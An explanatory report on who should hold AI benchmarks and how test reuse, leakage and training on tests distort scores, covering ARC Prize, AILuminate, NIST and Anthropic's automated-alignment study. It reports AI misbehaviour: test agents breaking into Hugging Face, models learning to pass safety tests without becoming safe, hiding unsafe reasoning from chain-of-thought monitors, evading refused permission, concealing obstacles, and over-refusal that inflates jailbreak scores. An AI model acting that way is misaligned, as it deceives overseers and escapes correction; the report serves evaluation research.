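The method leaves fewer items to score. For a model that solves 70% of LiveCodeBench's problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points on the newest 175, compared with 1.4 on the full set. Custodians also have to keep paying for new items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that items written by people are better but slow and expensive to produce, while those written by language models are cheaper but of doubtful quality. LiveCodeBench avoids much of this work by taking its problems from contest sites, but few subjects other than programming have a steady supply of new problems with reliable answers.

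Using problems that appeared after a model was trained fully protects only against training on them. A developer can still run 20 finished models on the new problems and release the top scorer, whose score then has the selection bias described earlier. For certification, the developer would have to choose one model before the new problems appeared. The problems would then be a fresh test, and the custodian could publish them immediately without affecting the result.

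Dated items also depend on developers giving accurate cutoffs, including for any later rounds of training. Supporters of open tests therefore want developers to disclose when they have trained on a test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* cites an appeal by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) for language-model developers to report the overlap between their training data and the tests they use. A useful report would include the number of test items that appeared in the training data and the model's score on the rest. Outsiders usually can't check such a report because they can't see the training data.

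### When developers train on the test

The strongest objection to open tests is that a developer can train a model on the questions and answers, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the model has the skill or memorized the answers. New questions solve this only for models that already exist, because developers can train the next model on them.

The best reply is that a test used to improve systems doesn't also have to certify them. The speech researchers who tested themselves every hour wanted to know whether their latest change had helped. Hardt gives the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Developers used it to choose promising designs, which they then scaled up for ImageNet. For that choice they needed only the ranking, and popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. This is true even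 though more than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, and by textbook standards so much reuse should have ruined it.

This reply is weaker for language models. In the ImageNet period, competitors generally trained on the same public data, so a better score usually meant a better method. Developers now train on huge, differing collections of web text, and a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before comparing them, rather than trying to prevent such preparation. Model rankings then agree more closely across benchmarks.

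Equal preparation suits a researcher deciding which model to build on. It's less useful to a buyer, because the score is for a specially trained copy, not the product on sale. It also requires training each model further, which the owners of commercial models may not allow.

The reply also depends on people continuing to use the score only to guide development. Hardt observes that chief executives now quote their companies' MMLU results in presentations to shareholders. Shareholders are outsiders who want to know how good the product is, and they can't learn that from a test that anyone can train on.

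## The case for tests held by the developer

If a developer keeps its test private, rivals can't train on the items, and accidental contamination is unlikely. The developer can still train on them deliberately, and it has an interest in a high score. The best argument for letting developers hold tests anyway is that they can test a model earlier and more often than anyone else, and they know more about how it behaves.

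### What a developer can do that outsiders can't

Outsiders often first see a model shortly before its release, but a model can do harm well before then. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company first trains and tests a model in isolated computer systems, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it. OpenAI says it evaluates the model and its safeguards at each of these three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. Tests that outsiders run at release come too late to prevent harm during the first two stages.

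Early tests can also help a company decide whether to start a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a grader's scores. The company first wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended, so it did smaller training runs and tests.

Developers also need to run more tests than an outside custodian is likely to allow. OpenAI says it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests that can keep up. Its experts do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three company policies, which typically call for tests during training as well as before and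 after deployment.

A developer can also learn what to test from its own mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and worked on the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. An outside evaluator who had never seen the failures might not have thought to test for them.

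The developer also has its old models and training data. OpenAI built a set of tests for how well a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning, then ran the full set on four earlier models. A developer can search its training data for test items.

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may need questions and answer keys that would themselves be useful for making one. A developer that writes and runs such a test itself doesn't have to send these materials to anyone. It also doesn't have to give outsiders a version of the model without safeguards, which an evaluator may need to find out what the model can do.

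### Keeping a test from the people who train the model

A company can own a test and still keep it from the staff and software that build its models. A separate group stores the items and runs the test, and the training team gets neither the items nor the scores until it has finished training.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is an example of this separation. In the study, AI agents did the work of a training team. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model. For each behaviour, one benchmark was off limits to the agents.

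1. The researchers told the agents which behaviour to fix, named three to five benchmarks for it and gave the model's starting scores. They showed the agents no test examples and did not mention the held-out benchmark.
2. An agent proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitoring program read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and passed it to a separate evaluation program.
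4. The evaluation program returned scores on the named benchmarks, along with a pass or fail on general ability. The agent then tried to do better, for up to 48 hours.

The operating system blocked the agents from the held-out data. But most of the held-out benchmarks were published and the agents could search the web, so the researchers also relied on the monitoring program to reject any method that used those benchmarks.

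Some held-out benchmarks were more similar than others to the ones the agents were working on. The researchers held out a different dataset for hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support), but for power seeking they held out new games from the same benchmark the agents were optimising for. Keeping items separate was therefore easier than finding a test with a different design.

OpenAI's published rules deal largely with who judges the evidence. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing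 any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

A test isn't held-out just because a separate group judges the results. An advisory group can weigh a score carefully and still overestimate the model if the training team has spent months raising that score. Anyone relying on an internal result needs to know who could see the test items, how many scores the training team received, and whether the team trained the model on its failures.

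These questions matter especially for a test that a company keeps for years. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that when the company finds a new kind of failure, it often creates a fixed set of tasks to detect it and tracks the results across generations of models. The system cards for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's published reports on its models, describe such tests. Some check whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal of permission, and others check whether a model hides the obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task. A fixed set is good for detecting the return of an old problem, but it gives weaker evidence about problems in general because developers have already worked on the failures it covers.

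### What to do when a model fails a safety test

If the insurance team's model fails its questions about flood cover, the team will naturally train it on flood cover. A developer whose model fails a safety test may want to do the same, but the model could then learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

Suppose developers build 1,000 models and 300 of them are misaligned, meaning they would act against their developers' intentions. A safety test flags 80% of the misaligned models and mistakenly flags 10% of the others. If the developers discard every flagged model, they lose 240 misaligned models and 70 good ones. Of the 690 that pass, 60 (8.7%) are misaligned.

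The developer could instead train the 310 flagged models until they pass. Suppose this repairs 120 of the 240 misaligned models, the other 120 only learn to pass, and the 70 good models stay good. All 1,000 models now pass, but 180 are still misaligned: the 60 that the test missed and the 120 that learned to pass it.

| What the developers do | Models left | Misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
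| Nothing | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Discard flagged models | 690 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Train flagged models until they pass | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Train them, then discard any that fail a second test | 774 | 36 | 4.7% |
| Discard any that fail either test, with no training | 579 | 12 | 2.1% |

Training repaired 120 models and reduced the misaligned share from 30% to 18%, but all the models now pass the first test, so it no longer gives evidence about which ones are safe. When the developers used the test to screen out failing models, a pass lowered the chance that a model was misaligned from 30% to 8.7%. To make the whole group that safe, training would have to repair about 89% of the misaligned models it was used on, and the developers couldn't tell from the first test whether it had.

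Developers can learn something from a second test if they haven't trained on it. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 144 of the 180 misaligned models, and 4.7% of the models that pass are misaligned. This is better than using the first test alone as a gate, and it leaves more models to use. Using both tests as gates without any training is safer still, but it discards 421 models.

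The 4.7% figure depends heavily on the second test being independent of the first. If the 120 models that learned to pass the first test also pass the second because the two tests are similar, about 15% of the final group will be misaligned. The developers will also need a third test if they train the 226 models that fail the second one until those models pass.

Real developers rarely have 1,000 models to choose from. A company may have only one, which took months to train, so it has a strong reason to repair that model rather than discard it. The percentages then describe the chance that this one model is misaligned. If the company discarded each failed model and started again, and each attempt independently had a 30% chance of being misaligned, the first model to pass would have an 8.7% chance of being misaligned, however many attempts it took. In practice, a company's attempts share methods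 and data, so a flaw that the test misses in one may be in all of them. The company will also use each failure to decide what to try next, which gradually turns the gate into an improvement target.

A gate also works badly if good models are rare. If 90% of models were misaligned, two-thirds of those that passed this test would still be misaligned. Developers would then need better training methods and a way to measure whether those methods worked.

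### Should developers train against safety tests?

Some alignment researchers think developers should use a test for misalignment only to reject models, and never train against it. Rejecting a model leaves the others unchanged, whereas training changes a model in whatever way raises its score, and learning to pass the test may be easier than becoming aligned. Others reply that developers have many imperfect measures of alignment, and that ordinary training already affects all of them to some degree. On this view, developers should choose which measures to train on and which to keep in reserve based on how easily a model can satisfy each one without becoming better aligned.

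*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says that training against detectors has some value. If researchers can detect misalignment, they can try different ways of removing it and see what works, perhaps even training against the detector. The more robust the detector is, the more useful this is. But when the detector stops finding anything, the training may have removed the misalignment or only made the detector miss it, and the researchers need some other measure to find out which.

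OpenAI trains against some evidence of unsafe behaviour and tries to keep the rest out of training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company is extending training against unsafe behaviour to more stages of its most advanced runs. It also trains models not to exploit weaknesses in the graders. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

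OpenAI's monitors look for signs of unsafe behaviour in that reasoning. If a grader also read it and penalised bad intentions, the model might learn to stop writing them down while continuing to act on them. The monitors would then find fewer signs, and nobody could tell whether the model had improved. Under the rule, the chain of thought serves as the second test in the example, because the developer uses it to check the model but doesn't train on it.

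The rule is hard to follow perfectly. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the chain of thought during some training of recent models. Redwood Research, an outside group, reviewed OpenAI's evidence on whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the company's analysis. The September guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how OpenAI deploys its models.

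The same guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise a test and set a level at which training or release must stop, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. OpenAI found, surprisingly, that models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

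Developers may be able to repair a model without training it on anything like the test. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic first trained a model on 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) closely resembling its tests for harmful behaviour by AI agents, then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens in which the model advises people facing ethical dilemmas. The second approach also reportedly improved results on held-out tests. If that holds up, a developer using the second approach could learn more from the original tests afterwards, because it would not have trained the model on similar text.

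### Did Anthropic's repairs hold up on other tests?

Chen and colleagues measured each repair by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model behaved well on 40% of items before training and 70% afterwards, it closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure across the named benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the figures together and takes a root. The researchers set the mean to zero if the model failed to improve on any benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on just one. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception.

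The repairs did carry over to the held-out benchmarks. For all ten behaviours, the method that ranked first on the named benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers did not use the held-out scores to pick those ten methods, so the selection bias described earlier does not affect this result.

Chen and colleagues did later use the held-out scores to choose the best of the leading methods for each behaviour, which they then tested on larger models and with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They point out that the held-out benchmark had by then become a validation set, so Petri served as the test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and length of conversation,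 and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Some of their other experiments had results closer to those of the example's 120 models that only learned to pass. When a team of agents worked on just one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap in one case and widened it by 11.9% in the other. The researchers then gave three teams different benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into helping with a harmful request. Every team improved its own score, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on the measures the teams hadn't seen.

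One reason for developers to hold tests is that a model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't. The researchers rejected the first group because they had a separate check for excessive refusals, but a developer with only the HarmBench score would have preferred those methods.

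Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in benchmark score may have done little to make the model safer. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers used Petri, where a lower score is safer, to audit methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the drop came by the middle of the ranking, although the benchmark scores kept rising after that. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each behaviour.

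They are also careful about what the scores can certify. The top method was the best of roughly 150 for each behaviour, so its score on the named benchmarks is probably too high. In 26 cases an agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier result. The check on general ability was also weak. All ten repaired models passed it, though all had become worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With only a few hundred items per benchmark, the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers say passing it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

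The study's trial on a more advanced model gives less independent evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. But in this trial the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, whereas Petri had been the final test for the small models. The developer would need a different final test for this model.

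## The case for tests held by an independent evaluator

A developer can keep its final test away from its training team, but buyers and regulators have to take its word for that. The developer also gains from a high score, and often only it knows how many versions it tested and which results it left out. Few universities would accept an exam certificate from candidates who had set and marked their own exam, even if most were honest. The same reasoning favours an independent evaluator, which holds the test items and tests systems that others have built.

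An independent evaluator can also give every company's model the same items under the same conditions. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a family of reasoning tests, points out that readers can't fairly compare self-reported scores because the tasks and prompting methods differ. But the evaluator has to hide the items from the companies it tests and still convince everyone else that the test is sound.

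### Private content with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose that custodians keep a test's content secret, including its scoring thresholds, and publish its design, including the studies that check whether the test measures what it should. If the design were secret too, a company could sell a test of "general intelligence" that mostly measured coding or recall of facts, and nobody outside the company would find out.

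Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential, supervises candidates and forbids them to disclose what they saw. It also publishes the test's specifications, the reasons for testing the skills it covers, and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. Outside testing specialists review how individual questions perform. A university can therefore judge whether SAT scores are useful to it without seeing the current questions. For the insurance company, the equivalent would be a study of whether AI models that scored higher on its hidden test later gave customers better answers.

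The comparison with the SAT fails in one respect, because a student forgets most of the questions, while an evaluator testing a commercial model usually sends the full text of every item to the developer's computers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT, and that custodians must keep replacing items or limit how often anyone sees them.

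### What game theory adds

Keeping test items secret makes it harder to train on them. Truong and colleagues argue that secrecy can also change where a developer puts its effort. They describe testing as a game in which the custodian sets the test and the developer then decides how to change its model to score well, which takes some effort.

Suppose the insurance company's test covers flood and motor policies. The team has ten weeks, and each week of work on a topic adds one point to its score on that topic. If the company announces that flood questions make up 80% of the total score, the team will spend all ten weeks on flood policies and raise its total by 8 points. If the company instead tosses a coin to decide which topic counts for 80%, and keeps the result secret, ten weeks on flood policies will add either 8 points or 2, while five weeks on each topic will add 5 points either way.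 Both plans add 5 points on average, so a team that dislikes risk will work on both topics.

Publishing equal weights wouldn't have this effect, because a team that found flood questions slightly easier to improve would spend all its time on them. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model by the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which secret weights can beat the best published ones when the party being tested dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the examiner does.

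Truong and colleagues draw on two other results. Braverman and Garg studied rules for sorting people who can pay to look better than they are, and found that a rule needs some randomness to strike the best balance between accurate decisions and wasted spending. A hidden test has this randomness if the custodian keeps changing the items, since the same model may then get a different score each time. Bernheim and Whinston showed that when a contract can't cover everything that matters, it is often best to leave some of the measurable terms open too. A custodian might likewise delay choosing its pass mark, so that developers have less information for guessing it.

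Some research finds drawbacks to secrecy. Hiding a rule can make its decisions less accurate if whoever set it doesn't know what the people being tested think it is. Those people can also pool their results to work out a fixed rule, which gives an advantage to whoever has the most information to share. Secrecy is also less useful if preparing for the test makes AI models better at the real task. All the theoretical models discussed here cover simpler situations than AI testing, so they give a custodian reasons to hide something but don't show how much to hide.

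The line between content and design is not always clear either. Truong and colleagues would hide the rule for marking an answer and the formula for the total score, which they treat as content, but they also want custodians to publish their scoring criteria. This matters most in certification, where a developer whose model fails would find it hard to contest the result without knowing the pass mark and how the custodian calculated the total.

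### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

In ARC Prize's tests, called ARC-AGI, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions the system answers by filling in a grid, and in the third it plays small games. ARC Prize gives different people access to different tasks.

| Set | Who receives the tasks | How ARC Prize uses them | What a score can support |
|---|---|---|---|
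| Public | Anyone | Research and development | A developer's own choices between methods |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Its leaderboard of verified scores, and live standings in its competition | A comparison of commercial models, with some risk of leakage |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Final ranking in the competition | A claim that an offline system can solve tasks its builders haven't seen |

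The competition uses the two hidden sets as Gal described. Under the 2026 rules, entrants must publish their solutions before they receive their private scores. According to ARC Prize, entries also run without internet access. This keeps the private tasks from leaving the test computer, but it means the best-protected tasks can't be used to test models that entrants can reach only over the internet, such as GPT and Claude, which many buyers want to know about.

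For those models, ARC Prize uses the semi-private set and accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It requires each company to agree not to store the tasks, and it turns off web search during tests because a search could expose a task online. It releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year. It tells companies not to expect repeated feedback for improving their models, although its published policy sets no fixed limit on submissions.

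ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so overfitting should raise public scores more than semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, developers may have begun to overfit the semi-private tasks as well. But the gap will also narrow as models approach perfect scores on both sets, so the check works less well then.

When outside researchers submit an open-source system for verification, ARC Prize requires its public and semi-private scores to agree within a set margin. The margin is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the sets differ in difficulty, but only 3 on ARC-AGI-2. That limit is tight because the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If a system could solve half of all such tasks, its score on 120 random ones would have a standard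 error of 4.6 points. Even if its public score were exactly 50%, the two scores would differ by more than 3 points about half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce this error, but some honest submissions could still fail the check by chance.

A panel of academics reviews ARC Prize's policy, but not each result. The organisation takes donations from AI companies and says that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing.

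A public design still helps developers prepare, because they can study the published tasks and write thousands of similar ones for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against a previous record of 7.8%, and that ARC Prize attributed the lead to better logical reasoning. The score alone couldn't establish that, because practice on many similar games would probably also raise a model's score, even if hidden items make it unlikely that the model has memorised the answers.

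### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, gives developers much more practice material. Its AILuminate benchmark tests whether chat systems respond safely to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and medical advice. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for each language. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into the two sets.

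A developer can take four versions of the test, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists with the conditions for each.

| Version | Prompts | What judges the responses | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 from the practice set | Open-source models | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open-source models | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
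| Official | The hidden prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes, after validation |

MLCommons prohibits publishing any results except official ones, though developers can discuss the others internally. This rule directly addresses what Koyejo calls migration. A company may use its practice score to improve a chatbot, but it can't advertise the chatbot with that score.

The rule on publication doesn't stop a developer from training on the practice prompts. A custodian can forbid that too, but usually has to check for violations by looking for practice scores well above the official ones.

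A small difference is harder to interpret. Because both sets came from the same pool, training on the practice prompts may also raise the official score. Some of that improvement may come from safer behaviour and some from familiarity with how these suppliers write. To tell the two apart, MLCommons would need prompts from suppliers whose work developers hadn't seen.

A developer that ran the online practice test repeatedly might also learn which wording the private evaluator accepts and use it in the official test. Limiting the number of practice runs would reduce this risk.

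The size of the official test is a clear strength. The test has 100 times as many items as the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, so its standard error is about a tenth as large, or less than half a percentage point if the prompts are independent. If MLCommons divided the prompts evenly among the 12 hazards, each would have about 1,000, and the standard error for one hazard would be at most 1.6 percentage points.

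### Competitions with a deadline

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that a hidden test offers too little protection if the custodian keeps using it. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a competition host that Google owns, so they have an interest in its conclusion.

They argue that a test of a language model should show how well it handles problems unlike any in its training data. Since nobody can be sure what that data contains, they treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this standard, no fixed public test can be both easy to rerun and safe from leaks. They would give up exact reruns and have evaluators repeat the procedure with new tasks each time.

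In a competition, thousands of teams attempt a new task at the same time, so it is new to all of them. Some organisers ask questions that nobody can answer yet. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The Konwinski Prize, a version of SWE-bench, freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems that arose in the meantime. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a team of mathematicians wrote new problems.

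Kaggle can also run submitted models on its own computers with no network connection, so the test items never leave. But even careful organisers can reveal the answers by mistake. In a contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so entrants could find the answers from the timestamps. The artificial signals also had a slightly different average from the background because the program that made them used lower numerical precision. Sculley and colleagues argue that competition entrants find such faults quickly because so many teams are looking for an advantage.

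One objection to competitions is that a deadline may exclude better methods that arrive later. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining the entries has never improved much on the best ones, so a competition already gets nearly everything it can from its data. That result is weak evidence about methods nobody had invented by the deadline.

A competition is good for comparing the systems that entered it, but a buyer who wants to know about a model released the following year will need a new one, because the old tasks may have leaked by then. Offline competitions also require developers to hand over their models, and companies that sell access over the internet may refuse.

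### Sending test items to the developer

The organisers of a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argue that private tests would make contamination "impossible by design", because developers can't train a model on a test they don't have. That holds only if the questions stay private. To test most commercial models, an evaluator sends each question through the developer's API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. The question therefore reaches the developer's servers in readable form. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but a developer that saved the questions could pay experts to answer them.

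Many researchers once sent test data to developers without this protection. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and estimated that in the first year after the models' release, researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks under terms that let OpenAI use the data to improve its models. The study couldn't establish how much of this data OpenAI actually trained on.

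Developers now offer business customers stricter terms. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company never trains on retained data without the customer's express permission. Customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after it returns the answer.

Zero retention has exceptions that matter to evaluators. Anthropic keeps data for 29 days if a customer uses batch processing, which sends many requests together, and for up to 30 days if the model runs code on Anthropic's servers. If its automated safety systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. Safety tests contain the kind of prompts those systems are meant to flag, so zero retention may protect them less well than tests of grammar or arithmetic.

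Sculley and colleagues add that an evaluator has to trust the developer not to change its terms. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the purpose was to support its safety work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, because doing so would have exposed its hidden tasks.

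Businesses also objected to the retention requirement, and Anthropic relaxed it in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until Anthropic introduced a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's documentation still lists Fable 5.1 and the newer Fable 5.2 as requiring 30-day retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception. An evaluator that insists on zero retention therefore needs permission from the company whose model it wants to test.

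Testing through an API also leaves the developer in control of what answers the questions. Anthropic screened prompts to Fable 5 for dangerous subjects, and the API refused flagged prompts unless the evaluator chose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score combines the answers of two models, and the second marks as failures some questions that Fable 5 might have answered correctly, so neither measures Fable 5's own ability on the whole test.

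Evaluators can rely less on developers' promises not to keep test questions if they use each question only once, on a finished model, because the developer then gains little by keeping it. Evaluators might be able to reuse questions if they ran tests in secure enclaves, protected hardware that could hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

Single-use items are expensive. An evaluator that tests ten models a year with 500 new items each needs 5,000 items, and has to show that the sets are equally difficult before it compares the scores. It can save money by testing several companies' models on the same set in the same week and then retiring the set. If one company's model isn't ready that week, the evaluator can hold back a randomly chosen part of the items for that model.

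## The case for tests held by a public authority

An independent evaluator can usually test a commercial model only on terms the developer accepts. A public authority may be able to insist on its own terms. It can keep a product off the market until the maker produces test results, or refuse to buy untested products. It usually has no AI product to sell, and its staff can have clearance for material that would be dangerous or illegal for others to hold.

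The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that testers without a conflict of interest are more credible, both when they score a system and when they choose which risks to test for. It adds that state testers can use national security information. For example, testers who know how a hostile group plans its attacks can better judge which kinds of help from an AI model would matter.

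Few authorities have all these advantages. The agency that runs the US government's face recognition tests has full custody of the images, but the tests are voluntary. The US medical regulator can keep a product off the market, but it leaves the test data with the manufacturer.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which prepared DARPA's speech recordings in the 1980s, has also long tested face recognition software. It has split its programme, formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), for software that identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), for other processing of face images. According to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025), the procedures for taking part did not change with the names.

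Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, describe how the test works.

1. The developer sends NIST its software as a compiled library, a form that a computer can run but people can't easily read.
2. NIST runs the software on a few validation images and checks that it gives the same output as on the developer's computers. These images may not resemble the ones in the test.
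3. NIST checks the software's speed, then runs it on sequestered images, which developers never see.
4. NIST publishes the error rates and keeps the images.

The software can't contact a server or adapt to the test images. If NIST catches the software trying to connect, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its test reports.

Face recognition developers give NIST their software to test, so the test items never go to the developer. This avoids the main weakness of testing through an API. In return, NIST promises to use the software only for the agreed test and not to pass it on without permission. The arrangement suits face recognition because companies in that field normally ship finished software to their customers. The owner of a leading language model would be handing over something much more valuable, and NIST would need far more computing power to run it.

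NIST also prevents developers from hiding bad results. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), nobody can take part anonymously, and a developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. A developer can still compare many versions before submitting one, but this doesn't inflate its NIST score if it compares them using its own images.

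Repeated submissions could inflate the score, so NIST accepts only one from each developer every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing power. Ten years of submissions at this rate would add about 1.7 points to a score on 10,000 yes-or-no items, according to the formula for the voting attack. A developer could gain somewhat more by using NIST's reports, which give separate error rates for different datasets, groups of people and types of image.

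NIST's stronger protection against tuning is to run finished software on new images. It treats each developer's two most recent algorithms as current and runs them on each new dataset it acquires. ELFT (2026), a related fingerprint test, did this in March, adding more than 2,000 prints that had never been public and running every active algorithm on them.

A public authority can also test on material that developers aren't allowed to have. Face recognition is used, for example, to identify children in images of sexual abuse. NIST tells developers that it can't supply such images and that possessing them is illegal in most countries. Instead, it describes the difficulties: the children may be any age up to 17, they may be lying down, and hair or limbs may cover their faces.

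Public testers can measure things that vendors have little reason to advertise. In a 2019 report, NIST measured how accuracy varied between demographic groups for nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers. It used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, a collection that few private evaluators could assemble. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others, and the size of the difference varied widely.

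NIST does not declare that any product passes, and companies that quote their results must add that NIST does not endorse them. Like Cronbach's ideal evaluator, the agency informs buyers and leaves them to judge. The results still matter commercially. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that a NIST evaluation is expected or required for many public and private contracts, so the test can be hard for a company to avoid even though it is voluntary.

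### The FDA's rules on reusing test data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance that directly addresses the reuse of test data. It covers computer-assisted detection software, which marks places on a scan where a doctor should look for something abnormal, such as a colon polyp. The FDA must find that the software is as safe and effective as a comparable product already on the market before the manufacturer can sell it.

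Manufacturers are strongly tempted to reuse test scans. Good scans are hard to obtain, because somebody has to establish what disease each patient had and where it was. The FDA may also treat a change to the training data or the algorithm's settings as significant enough to need a new assessment, so a company that keeps improving its product may have to test it many times.

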